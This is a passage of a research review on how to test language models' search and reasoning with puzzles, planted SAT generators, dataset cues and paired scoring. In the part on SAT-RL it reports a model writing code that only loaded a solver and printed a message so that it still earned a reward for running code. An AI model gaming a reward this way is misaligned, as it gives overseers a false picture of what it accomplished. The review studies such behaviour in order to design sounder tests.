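*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply largely written by Claude Opus, pointed out that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, so the models had lost marks for failing to find one. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases. They replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs on, and that in the three-pair puzzle, which has an 11-move solution, the first mistake came as early as the fourth move.

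Lawsen's other main objection was that the models ran out of tokens, or stopped because they expected to. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for roughly 12 disks, so it can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models choose to stop early, citing an output in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. But stopping early wouldn't explain the wrong moves that Shojaee and colleagues found with eight disks, the first of which typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

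Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still failed at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also concluded that token limits were not the main problem in this range.

Occasional slips explain part of the collapse, since they add up over a long solution as they do over a long search. A model that slips on 1% of moves would finish the 255 moves for eight disks without a mistake only 8% of the time. But a constant slip rate doesn't fit all the results. A first error around move 50 suggests a rate of about 2%. At that rate, a model would complete the 31 moves for five disks only 53% of the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at that size. It also sometimes made its first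 error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten. The models seem to have become less reliable at each step as the puzzle grew, which is a failure to carry out a procedure and has little to do with search.

Shojaee and colleagues were surprised that giving the models an algorithm didn't help. For Tower of Hanoi, this is to be expected if the models already knew the algorithm, and Lawsen found that they did. When asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues also tried a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, and again saw no improvement. But the algorithm they supplied for it tries every legal move and backtracks, so the models still had to do the whole search.

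The River Crossing results are more informative about search. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten attempts at each. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, and had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat that holds two. It did worst, and used the most tokens, on four and five pairs with a boat that holds three. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute this to those puzzles having very few solutions. The hardest puzzles were therefore among the smaller ones, where the simple method of moving complete pairs doesn't work. The experiment was small and tested only one model, but the results are what one would expect if search was the difficulty.

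### Counting cells in a corridor

In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) set out to measure long-range planning with very simple Sokoban boards. Each board is a corridor of 5 to 100 cells, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. They tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b on 80 boards, with each corridor in four orientations. Accuracy dropped sharply once the solution was longer than about 25 to 30 moves.

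These boards don't require search because the only useful move is always another step in the same direction. There are no dead ends, since the wall stops the box on the goal. The model only has to work out the corridor's length and write the right number of identical moves. Monti and colleagues think miscounting is the main reason for the errors, and they describe the boards as a sanity check that leaves out branching and deadlocks.

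SokoBench's second experiment supports this. GPT-5-mini only had to describe the board in a formal language, and a conventional planning program then found the moves, but this helped only modestly. In 320 trials, the model made a syntax error only seven times, but it often described a corridor of the wrong length, so the planner correctly solved the wrong board. The counting errors remained even when another program did the search, so SokoBench measures bookkeeping.

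Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, tried to remove the bookkeeping instead. They used the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a 3 × 3 frame. It has 181,440 solvable positions, none more than 31 moves from the goal. GPT-5 solved up to 30% of 50 puzzles when it had to write out the whole solution at once, and many failures across models were illegal moves. The researchers then tracked the board themselves, listed the legal moves and asked for one move at a time, up to 50 moves per puzzle. None of the four models solved a single puzzle, and they often moved in loops.

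Schepanowski and Ling take this as evidence of weak planning. But the new format also made the model choose each move separately, from a prompt containing only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move. A model that had worked out a ten-move plan would have had to work it out again each time. GPT-5 scored lower with more help than without it, so the format itself probably caused some of the failures. A better version would let the model keep its plan and check that each move is legal as it goes.

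### Language models against planners

Later models can write out much longer plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, revised 2026) compared language models with conventional planning programs in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Sokoban, Blocksworld, operating an elevator and painting floor tiles. The researchers generated 45 new tasks for each domain so that the models couldn't have seen them in training. The largest had 477 blocks in Blocksworld and 78 boxes in Sokoban.

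Each model received a formal description of the task, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common pitfalls. It had one attempt and no tools, and a program checked whether its plan was valid. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, and the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234.

Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in the tasks with a random string to find out how much the models relied on familiar words. This doesn't affect a planner, which uses only the logical structure, but a model that recalls what people usually do with "trucks" and "packages" loses that help.

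| System | All 360 tasks | With random names | 45 Sokoban tasks | With random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | 22 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 15 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 15 | 7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | 10 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 tasks with random names, so most of its score can't depend on familiar names. Random names don't rule out recall entirely, because a model can still recognize a puzzle from its rules. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognized Sokoban, Blocksworld, Floortile and Transport this way, but never the other four domains. If its success had depended on recognition, it should have lost many more tasks in the four domains it didn't recognize than in the four it did, but it lost seven in each group.

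The overall score doesn't measure search, though. Gemini's lead comes from two domains, Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 89 of 90 tasks and the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini solved 156. Corrêa and colleagues note that Childsnack and Spanner have repetitive action patterns. In Spanner, an agent collects spanners on the way to a gate and uses them to tighten nuts there, so picking up every spanner it passes is enough. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and then built the required stacks. This always works and needs no search, so it is another case of using a problem's structure soundly.

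Sokoban is the domain where a simple rule is least likely to be enough, and there the planner solved 22 boards while the AI system solved 15. Fifteen is still a substantial result for a system that has to track every box in text, but a tester would have to measure each board, not just count the total, to find out how much search those boards needed.

### Measuring how much search a board needs

The most direct measure is the number of positions that a named program examines before it finds a solution. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a simple Sokoban solver that stores the player's cell and the set of cells with boxes. It explores all positions one move from the start, then all positions two moves away, and so on, so the first solution it finds is a shortest one. For measuring search, it is better to count positions as the same if the player can walk between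 them without pushing a box, because walking across an empty room doesn't involve a real choice. Running a second solver with a good heuristic helps identify boards that are large but easy.

A second measure is the share of positions that are dead ends. On a small board, a program can list every position reachable from the start and then work backwards from the solved positions. Any position that the backward search doesn't reach is a dead end. In an empty 5 × 5 room with one box and a goal in the center, 16 of the 25 cells are fatal for the box. These are the cells along the walls, where the player would have to stand inside the wall to push the box away from it. If the goal is against the middle of one wall in the same room, only 13 cells are fatal.

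A puzzle is also harder when mistakes take longer to become visible. A box in a corner is clearly stuck, but a box in the middle of a wall with no goal along it can still slide, so a system that only checks whether boxes can move will waste time on a lost position. With several boxes, a bad push may block a passage that the player doesn't need until much later. A tester can measure this delay by counting the positions a solver explores after a fatal push before it rules out a solution. The same kind of delay makes formulas near the satisfiability threshold hard.

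The number of solutions affects how likely a system is to solve a board by luck. A program can estimate this likelihood by playing the board at random thousands of times and recording how often it wins within a fixed number of moves. Boards that random play often solves are poor tests of search, even when their shortest solution is long.

Many tests use cruder measures. *PACE*, for example, sets Sokoban difficulty by the number of boxes. Adding boxes increases both the number of possible positions and, on average, the solution length. *Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026) takes a more informative approach, using logistic regression on 1,000 railway puzzles to estimate how strongly each of several puzzle properties predicts a model's success. This can distinguish between properties that tend to occur together, if the set has enough puzzles in which they occur separately.

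Building that separation into the boards is more reliable. A tester could choose pairs of Sokoban boards with the same size, the same number of boxes and a shortest solution of 40 moves, where a solver examines 500 positions on the easy board and 50,000 on the hard one. A third board could have the easy board's boxes and walls but a long winding path before the first push, which adds moves without adding choices. A model that loses track of the board should do worse on the third board than on the easy one. A model that struggles with search should do about equally well on those two and worse on the hard board.

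## How can instances be generated without giving the answer away?

A test that controls how much computation a solver needs requires hundreds of formulas or boards, and the tester has to know the right answer to each. A program can generate an instance first and then solve it, which is slow if the instance is hard. It can also choose the answer first and build the instance around it, which is fast but tends to leave traces of the answer in the instance.

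### Fast generators produce an easier problem

*It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proves a limit on generators that run in polynomial time and always label their instances correctly. Suppose such a generator produces instances of an NP-hard problem, meaning one at least as hard as every problem in NP. Unless NP = coNP, sorting those instances into "yes" and "no" is not NP-hard.

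The proof relies on the random bits that the generator draws. If someone keeps the bits that produced an unsatisfiable formula, anyone can rerun the generator on them and get the same formula with the label "unsatisfiable". Since the generator never mislabels a formula, this proves that the formula has no solution. The bits therefore serve as a certificate, and it is short because a generator that runs in polynomial time can draw only polynomially many bits. The same goes for satisfiable formulas, so every instance from the generator has a short certificate for its answer.

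Unless NP = coNP, some unsatisfiable formulas have no short certificate. If a fast program could translate every formula into one of the generator's instances with the same answer, the bits the generator used to produce that instance would also certify the original formula. So if NP and coNP differ, no such program exists, and there are some formulas the generator can never produce.

The theorem doesn't establish how easy the generated instances are, and they can be trivial. Yehuda and colleagues construct an NP-hard problem in which the first bit of a long instance almost always reveals the answer, whichever fast generator produced it. They start from a hard set of strings that fast programs almost never generate. A string starting with 1 is a "yes" instance if the rest of it is outside the set, and a string starting with 0 is a "yes" instance if the rest is inside. Since the rest of a generated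 string is almost always outside the set, the answer is almost always "yes" when the first bit is 1 and "no" when it is 0.

An instance can be hard to solve even when the program that generated it has the answer. For example, a program can multiply large random primes, and the test question can be whether the product has a prime factor below some limit. The primes prove the answer, whether it is yes or no. The system being tested is given the product but not the primes, and finding them gets much harder as the numbers grow.

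### The database-query experiment

Yehuda and colleagues also tested a common way of generating data. Their task was the NP-complete problem of deciding whether the results of one database query include those of another, whatever the database contains. They labelled a starting set of query pairs with Vampire, an exact theorem prover, and generated 99 more from each pair by applying rewrites that preserve the answer, such as merging two variables.

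Five neural networks, each trained on 15 million pairs, averaged 94.2% on 500,000 new pairs made the same way. Two other test sets had exact labels and no rewrites. The first contained all 537,477,120 pairs in which both queries have two conditions. The networks did worse on it, although answering "no" every time would have scored over 90%. They did worse still on the second, which contained 250,000 balanced pairs with ten conditions in one query and eight in the other.

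Yehuda and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to exploit some property of the generation method. That is plausible, but query size may also explain part of the drop, because the two extra test sets were near opposite ends of the size range. A solver-labelled test set with the same mix of sizes as the training data would have isolated the effect of the rewrites.

### What escapes the theorem

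The theorem doesn't apply to slow generators, and a test needs far fewer instances than a training set. An exact solver that takes ten minutes per formula can label 1,000 formulas in about a week on one processor core, but would need 285 years to label 15 million. A tester can therefore draw random formulas near the satisfiability threshold, where satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas are both common, and solve each one.

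Checking instances with a solver limits the tester to those the solver can finish. Achlioptas, Jia and Moore ran into this in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, where they needed satisfiable formulas to test incomplete solvers, which look for solutions but can't prove that none exist. They note that using a complete solver to filter out unsatisfiable formulas greatly limits how large and hard the remaining ones can be. This matters less for testing language models, because modern solvers can still finish formulas that are already inconveniently long for a model to read.

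The theorem also doesn't apply to a generator whose labels have a tiny chance of being wrong, because the random bits then no longer prove the label. For example, a random 3-SAT formula with 200 variables and 1,200 clauses has 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ expected solutions, so a program can label it unsatisfiable without solving it. But the tester still needs satisfiable formulas of the same size, and random draws will almost never produce one.

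### How a planted solution shows

The usual way to generate instances is to plant a solution by choosing an assignment, then drawing random clauses and discarding any that it violates. A three-literal clause has eight possible sign patterns, and the planted solution violates exactly one of them.

Discarding that pattern biases the signs of the literals toward the hidden solution. Suppose the hidden solution sets every variable to true. Of the seven remaining patterns, three have one positive literal, three have two, and one has three. That makes 3 + 6 + 3 = 12 positive literals out of 21, so a literal agrees with the hidden solution with probability 4/7, or 57%, instead of 1/2.

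A program can exploit this by majority vote, giving each variable the value that makes most of its literals true. Near the threshold, a variable appears about 13 times, and the vote is right for about 70% of such variables. That gives about 35 correct values out of 50, a much better starting point for local search than a random assignment. The vote is right for about 87% of variables with 20 clauses per variable and over 99% with 100, so in a dense formula it recovers nearly the whole solution without search.

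The tilt in the signs can also reveal which formulas are satisfiable if a test mixes planted satisfiable formulas with random unsatisfiable ones. By a rough calculation, a rule that only measures how lopsided the signs are would correctly classify about 70% of formulas with 50 variables near the threshold, and nearly 90% of those with 200.

Achlioptas and colleagues tested solvers on formulas with 1,000 to 3,000 variables and densities from 20 to 60. The solver zChaff made 100 to 100,000 times fewer branchings on formulas with one planted solution than on ordinary random ones. Satz gained almost nothing, because it always tries "false" first, so the planted solution lies at a random place in its search tree. A tester who measures hardness with a solver like Satz could therefore miss a shortcut available to a system that counts signs.

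### Better hiding places

To fix this, Achlioptas and colleagues plant two solutions that are exact opposites. The generator then also discards clauses whose three literals all agree with the first solution, since the second violates them. In the six remaining patterns, 9 of the 18 literals agree with the first solution, so the probability is back to 1/2 and the vote gives no information about the solution. These formulas were almost as hard for zChaff as random unsatisfiable ones.

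Pairs of literals still give information about the hidden solution. Every clause now has one or two literals that are true under that solution, so two literals from the same clause have different truth values with probability 2/3, compared with 1/2 in a random formula. Jia, Moore and Strain (2005), in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively*, note that the local search program WalkSAT solves such formulas in polynomial time. Once a few variables are biased towards one of the two solutions, neighbouring variables start to shift towards it too.

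Jia and colleagues plant only one solution but make some clauses rarer. A clause with t literals that agree with the solution gets a weight of qᵗ, so q = 1 is ordinary planting and a smaller q penalizes clauses that agree strongly. The probability that a literal agrees is

q(1 + q)² / ((1 + q)³ − 1),

which equals 1/2 at q ≈ 0.618. Below that value the planting is deceptive, because most literals point away from the hidden solution.

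Feldman, Perkins and Vempala (2013), in *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions*, rank planting methods by how many literals of a clause one must examine together to find any trace of the solution. The number is one for ordinary planting, two for opposite solutions and for the balanced weighting, and three for parity planting, which keeps only the clauses in which an odd number of literals agree with the solution.

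| Method | A literal agrees with the hidden solution | Two literals of a clause differ under it |
|---|---|---|
| Random clauses, nothing hidden | 50% | 50% |
| One solution | 57% | 57% |
| Two opposite solutions | 50% | 67% |
| Balanced weighting, q = 0.618 | 50% | 62% |
| Deceptive weighting, q = 0.5 | 47% | 63% |
| Parity | 50% | 50% |

### What each method costs

Deceptive formulas are very hard for solvers that tend to set each variable to its more common sign. With 200 variables and q = 0.4, Jia and colleagues found that WalkSAT became impractical above a density of about 5. At lower densities, the formulas also have solutions that are far from the hidden one and closer to the majority signs, and solvers find these easily. The deception also fails against a system that sets variables against the majority sign, which a model could learn to do by training on such formulas. At q = 0.3,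 only 42% of literals agree with the hidden solution, so going against the majority is slightly more informative than following it is under ordinary planting.

Parity planting resists methods that rely on averages over many clauses. According to Feldman and colleagues, these methods include most standard approaches and need roughly n^(r/2) clauses, where n is the number of variables and r is the number of literals in the ranking above. For parity planting with 200 variables, that is about 2,800 clauses, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. But anyone who knows the planting method can turn each clause into a parity equation and solve the system by Gaussian elimination. This produces a genuine solution, but it is a shortcut that depends on the generator, because a clause doesn't logically imply its equation.

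Feldman and colleagues' defence is to mix in a small share of random clauses, which makes some of the equations wrong. The tester has to leave out any random clauses that violate the hidden solution, or the formula may become unsatisfiable. For small formulas, a little noise is not enough. If these filtered clauses make up 5% of the total, about 2% of the equations are wrong, and 50 equations picked at random are all correct about a third of the time, so an attacker with a 50-variable formula would need only a few tries. Raising the share to half cuts that chance to about six in a million, but 54% of the literals then agree with the solution, which brings back part of the tilt found in ordinary planting.

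Planting is called quiet when the resulting instances have the same statistics as random ones. *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Krzakala and Zdeborová, 2009) introduced the idea for graph colouring, where neighbouring vertices must have different colours. The method colours the vertices at random and then adds edges only between vertices of different colours. Each edge shows only that its two vertices differ in colour, not which colours they have. The planted graphs behave like random ones until they have too many edges. With five colours and more than 16 edges per vertex on average, a standard message-passing algorithm finds the planted colouring.

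This simple recipe doesn't work for satisfiability because it makes literals agree with the solution more than half the time. Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová (2012), in *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT*, adapted it by weighting the clauses so that literals agree half the time, and pointed out that Jia and colleagues' balanced value is a special case. Their calculations, which use the cavity method from physics, imply that the resulting formulas are equivalent to ordinary random ones up to a certain density. The method therefore gives a tester typical formulas with known solutions, but not a balanced mix of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, because almost all random formulas below that density are satisfiable.

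In *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry*, Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) extended quiet planting to several solutions, with any chosen pattern of differences between them. They argue that solvers can exploit solutions that are too similar. The guarantee against tilt weakens as the generator hides more solutions. In 3-SAT, their construction can hide up to three, but it then guarantees only that single literals show no tilt, and pairs of literals may still show one. The construction is also vulnerable to Gaussian elimination unless the tester adds noise.

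No one can currently prove that any of these methods is safe. A generator that quickly produces instances with their solutions, when no fast program can solve the instances alone, would be a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Proving that such a function exists would prove that P and NP differ. A tester can only check that the known attacks fail at the instance sizes in the test.

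### Cues without planting

Drawing instances at random and solving them afterwards avoids the traces of planting, but other cues remain. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang and colleagues used problems in which the task is to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C". A simple procedure solves these problems in polynomial time, so the theorem about NP-hard problems doesn't apply.

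They generated the problems in two ways. The rules-first method drew facts and rules at random and then worked out the answer. The labels-first method decided which statements were true and then drew facts and rules to match, much as planting does. Either method can produce any problem in the space. Here is how BERT did on problems that take six steps of reasoning:

| Training data | Test data from the same source | Test data from another source |
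|---|---|---|
| Rules first | 95.5% | 57.3% (labels first) |
| Labels first | 99.0% | 69.2% (rules first) |
| Both | 95.6% | 55.2% (labels first, slightly altered) |

The model trained on labels-first problems did even worse on two-step problems from the other method, at 53.0%, although BERT has the capacity to solve them all.

One of the cues was the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so problems with more rules are more likely to have the answer "yes". In the rules-first data, the answer was "yes" for half the problems with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80. Zhang and colleagues removed this cue for problems with up to 80 rules by discarding examples until both answers were equally common at each number of rules. To keep the data set the same size, they had to generate ten times as many problems. BERT's accuracy on six-step labels-first problems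 then rose from 57.3% to 68.1%, so the cue had lowered accuracy, but most of the gap remained.

Balancing three such features together would take at least 56 times as many problems, which is impractical for a training set of over half a million. A test of 1,000 problems would require generating at least 56,000, which is easy when each takes a fraction of a second to solve. The harder problem is that testers can only balance features they have thought of, whereas a matched pair also balances every feature its two members share.

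### When the generator becomes training data

A cue matters only if the system has had a chance to learn it. A language model that sees a planted formula for the first time may never count how often each variable is negated, but one trained on thousands of formulas from the same generator might learn to, and public generators make such training easy.

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) provide a public generator, *BeyondBench*, for 44 kinds of task and report more than 10¹⁵ possible instances of each. A model is therefore very unlikely to have seen a particular test item before. They say this protects against memorizing exact instances, and they count learning general strategies from similar problems as genuine learning. But a shortcut can also be a general strategy. BERT and the database-query networks did well on new instances from a familiar generator, and their accuracy dropped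 only when the source changed. The satisfiability items in *BeyondBench* also have only three to eight variables, so each has at most 256 possible assignments.

Keeping a generator secret helps for a while, but it is better to use one that reveals little even when published. Random formulas at the crossover with exact labels nearly meet this standard, because knowing how they were made barely helps predict which ones are satisfiable. With planted formulas, anyone who reads the code can learn which trace of the planting to look for.

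Sun and Meel's *SAT-RL* (2026) shows how hard it can be to interpret gains from this kind of training. They trained small language models to translate logic puzzles into code for solvers such as Z3. After a warm-up on synthetic problems, the models practised on 1,575 story puzzles from SATBench, earning rewards for correct verdicts, for code that ran, and for formulas logically equivalent to the one behind the story.

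The larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, improved from 14.1% to 97.2% on 525 other SATBench puzzles. Much of that gain came from learning the answer format, since fewer than 20% of the original model's answers were readable. The same model reached 83.5% when trained with ReTool, a comparison method that teaches tool use without pushing the model towards solvers or rewarding equivalent formulas.

These results aren't evidence that the model searches, because the solver does the searching. The model could still have overfitted to SATBench, and some results suggest this can happen. When Sun and Meel removed the reward for equivalent formulas, the model sometimes wrote code that only loaded Z3 and printed a message, which still earned the reward for running. It gave the right verdict on 91.2% of the puzzles, but only 80.6% of its formulas were equivalent to the true one, so on at least a tenth of the puzzles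 the verdict was right although the formula was wrong. With the full set of rewards, 94.0% of the formulas were equivalent.

The transfer results are evidence against a pure fit to the generator. Enigmata is a separate collection of 1,901 puzzles, and a program checks each answer. Accuracy there rose from 33.9% to 59.9%, compared with 47.9% for ReTool, so more than half of the gain also came from general practice with tools. The gains were uneven:

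| Puzzles | Before training | ReTool | SAT-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-breaking | 15.0% | 77.5% | 100.0% |
| Logic | 45.0% | 83.3% | 82.8% |
| Move sequences | 18.4% | 22.9% | 46.0% |
| Grids | 42.7% | 38.6% | 53.4% |

The model got only four more answers right in 240 attempts on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. It most likely learned to turn puzzles into constraints, which helps well beyond SATBench but much less on ordinary mathematics. Testing the trained model without its solvers would show whether it had also become better at searching by itself.

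A tester can check whether a model that works without a solver has fit to the generator by changing how the solutions are planted. One group of formulas could use ordinary planting, a second the balanced weighting, and a third the deceptive weighting with q = 0.5, all with 50 variables and 300 clauses. Calculations by Jia and colleagues suggest that few solutions far from the hidden one remain at that density. A majority vote would get about 73% of the variables right in the first group, 50% in the second and 41% in the third.

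The groups should be about equally hard for a solver that ignores the signs, such as Satz. A model that had learned to follow the signs would then do much better on ordinary planting than on the other two. A model that searches might also use the signs to choose which value to try first, so deceptive formulas could slow it down. With a larger token limit, it should recover from those bad first choices, while a model that only follows the signs would keep giving the same wrong answers.

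## How should answers be scored so that guessing fails?

Even if a generator leaves no clues to the answers in its formulas, a system can often guess the verdict correctly. A tester can guard against this by scoring formulas in matched pairs, asking for a certificate, or doing both.

### Models that answer "satisfiable" to almost everything

In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues tested 12 language models, the newest being GPT-5. They generated 320 random 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5, and labelled them with the solver MiniSat. They asked each model for a verdict, the number of branches and conflicts it had gone through, and a value for each variable if the formula was satisfiable.

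Most of the models called nearly every formula satisfiable. At a density of 3.5, where all the formulas were satisfiable, many of them were almost 100% accurate. At 5.0 and above, their accuracy fell towards zero. The exceptions were GPT-5, o1, DeepSeek's reasoning model and, oddly, the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only GPT-5 followed the real trend by answering "satisfiable" less often as density rose, though its rate of "satisfiable" answers fell later and much more gradually than the true share of satisfiable formulas.

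None of the models reproduced the solver's easy-hard-easy pattern. The number of branches they reported did not peak near the threshold, except that Claude 3.5 Haiku's count rose markedly there, but its verdicts were poor. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these numbers were a by-product of the text the models wrote and had little to do with real backtracking.

Hazra and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy dipped near the threshold and then recovered. Different kinds of guessing can explain much of the disagreement. If a model always answers "satisfiable", its accuracy equals the share of satisfiable formulas, which falls from nearly 100% to nearly zero as density rises. But Hazra and colleagues asked for an assignment, so a model that gave up returned an empty answer, which was usually right at high density because few formulas there are satisfiable.

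The formulas also differed in size, with at most ten variables in one study and 75 in the other. A model can solve some of the smaller formulas by luck or a short search, but has little chance of solving the larger ones that way. Zhang and colleagues asked for a step-by-step method but also told the models to output only the requested items, so models without hidden reasoning may have done hardly any work before answering.

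### Scoring both members of a pair

Zhang and colleagues then built a test in which giving the same answer every time earns nothing. They generated formulas with 5 to 140 variables at densities from 3.5 to 4.0 and kept only the unsatisfiable ones until they had 70 of each size. To make a satisfiable twin, they flipped the sign of one literal in a random clause. If that didn't work, they replaced a literal with another variable or deleted a clause, and used MiniSat to confirm that the result was satisfiable.

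The accurate differentiation rate is the share of pairs, each made up of one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable formula, in which the model judges both formulas correctly. A model that always answers "satisfiable" is right about one formula in every pair, so its accuracy is 50% but its accurate differentiation rate is 0.

On the smallest formulas, the models' paired scores were close to 1. From 25 variables up, every model except GPT-5 was about 50% accurate, and the paired scores often fell below 0.2. GPT-5 scored 0.79 at 25 variables and 0.35 at 50 variables, where only about 20% of its runs finished within the time limit.

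### What guessing earns on pairs

A model that always gives the same answer gets a paired score of 0, but random guessing does better. If a model answers "satisfiable" with probability p whatever the formula, and each answer is independent, it gets both verdicts right with probability p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when p is one half. A paired score of 0.2 is therefore no evidence that a model can tell the twins apart.

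Such a model also gets both verdicts wrong with probability p(1 − p). Subtracting the share of pairs with two wrong answers from the share with two right ones therefore gives zero, on average, for every kind of blind guessing:

| Strategy | Accuracy | Both right | Both wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "satisfiable" | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| "Satisfiable" 80% of the time, at random | 50% | 16% | 16% | 0 |
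| Fair coin | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Solves half the pairs, flips a coin on the rest | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 50 points |
| Right on all satisfiable formulas and 60% of the others | 80% | 60% | 0% | 60 points |

The difference is always twice the accuracy minus 100 points. Ordinary accuracy on a balanced set of pairs therefore already corrects for guessing, as long as readers remember that guessing scores 50%. The paired score also indicates how a model fails. At 50% accuracy, a paired score of 0 suggests that the model always gives the same answer, while a score of 0.25 suggests that it guesses at random. In a further test on graph colouring problems, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 77% and a paired score of 0.60. That is close to the 0.59 (0.77²) expected if its errors on the two twins were independent.

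GPT-5's score of 0.79 at 25 variables means it got about 55 of 70 pairs right, when coin flips would get 17 or 18. Its score of 0.35 at 50 variables is much weaker evidence. That score is higher than the share of runs that finished, so the unfinished runs can't have been counted as failures. Counting them as failures would lower the score to about 0.07. If the 50-variable test also used 70 pairs and GPT-5 finished 14 of them, it got about five right, and coin flips would do at least as well about a quarter of the time.

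Zhang and colleagues also rewrote the same formulas as vertex cover problems, which ask whether a small set of points in a graph touches every line. At 25 variables, GPT-5's paired score fell from 0.79 to about 0.27, hardly better than coin flips. The drop may be partly due to length, because the textbook translation turns a formula with 25 variables and 100 clauses into a graph with 350 points and 625 lines. Across all the models, the verdict on a formula matched the verdict on its graph 75.3% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign of stable decision rules, but a model that always answered yes would have matching verdicts 100% of the time.

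A tester can make lucky guesses rarer still by using larger groups. With two satisfiable and two unsatisfiable variants of one formula, a system that flips a coin for each answer has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right.

### How typical the pairs are

All 320 formulas with 75 variables and a density of 3.5 were satisfiable, so keeping only unsatisfiable formulas at that density would select unusual ones. They may, for example, contain an especially crowded group of clauses, and they may be easier or harder to refute than unsatisfiable formulas near the threshold.

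The satisfiable twins are unusual too. Every solution to a twin must make all three literals of the edited clause's original version false, because otherwise it would also solve the unsatisfiable formula. This puts three variables in the backbone. An ordinary formula with 50 variables and 175 clauses has about 80,000 expected solutions, and a twin of the same size probably has far fewer. The difference doesn't help a guesser, but the scores measure performance on nearly unsatisfiable formulas rather than typical ones with a density of 3.5.

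The idea of using such pairs goes back to NeuroSAT, a neural network that Selsam, Lamm and colleagues trained only to classify formulas as satisfiable or not (*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, 2018). Their generator adds random clauses one at a time until the formula becomes unsatisfiable, then flips one literal in the last clause. This always makes the formula satisfiable again, because every solution to the earlier clauses makes all the literals in the last clause false, and so satisfies that clause once any one of them is flipped.

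This method produces pairs near the crossover, where unsatisfiable formulas are common, and the twins have the same number of clauses and literals. The tester has to shuffle the clauses, because the twins always differ in the last one. Pairs that differ by one edit don't exist for large formulas well above the threshold. Panchenko's result implies that every assignment to such a formula violates many clauses, so changing one clause can't make it satisfiable.

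### Asking for the assignment

A tester can also make guessing fail by asking for a solution, not just a verdict of satisfiable or unsatisfiable. On the hardest level of *SATBench*, the set of 2,100 story puzzles made from formulas, GPT-4o's verdicts were right on 81.1% of the satisfiable puzzles and 18.9% of the unsatisfiable ones. Calling 81.1% of the puzzles satisfiable at random would, on average, give the same result.

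*SATBench* also asks for an assignment or an explanation of why none exists, and uses GPT-4o to judge whether that answer supports the verdict. On satisfiable puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right verdict 83.0% of the time but supported it only 46.1% of the time. For o4-mini, the figures were 95.0% and 73.2%. On unsatisfiable puzzles, Claude's drop was much smaller, from 66.4% to 61.1%. DeepSeek R1 gave the best explanations overall, although o4-mini most often gave the right verdict.

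The judge also makes mistakes. In a sample of 100 examples, people agreed with 93% of its judgments, and most of its errors came from reading an assignment incompletely and rejecting sound reasoning. The instructions tell the judge to treat any variable the model doesn't mention as false, so missing one true variable can turn a correct solution into a wrong one. A 7% error rate can't account for a drop of 37 points, but the judge is unnecessary here because a program can check an assignment perfectly.

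Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SATQuest*, used such a program. They made 140 pairs of formulas with 3 to 16 variables, adapting NeuroSAT's method, and asked for every answer as a string of zeros and ones. The verdict task counts only if the model gets both twins right. The other tasks ask for a satisfying assignment, an assignment that violates as few clauses as possible, and two kinds of clause set that explain why a formula is unsatisfiable. A minimal correction set is a set of clauses whose removal makes the formula satisfiable, and a minimal unsatisfiable set contradicts itself but becomes satisfiable if any clause is removed. These are the results for formulas in mathematical notation:

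| Task | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both verdicts right | 63% | 78% | 31% | 10% |
| Satisfying assignment | 86% | 76% | 54% | 18% |
| Fewest violated clauses | 71% | 62% | 36% | 10% |
| Minimal correction set | 44% | 41% | 26% | 1% |
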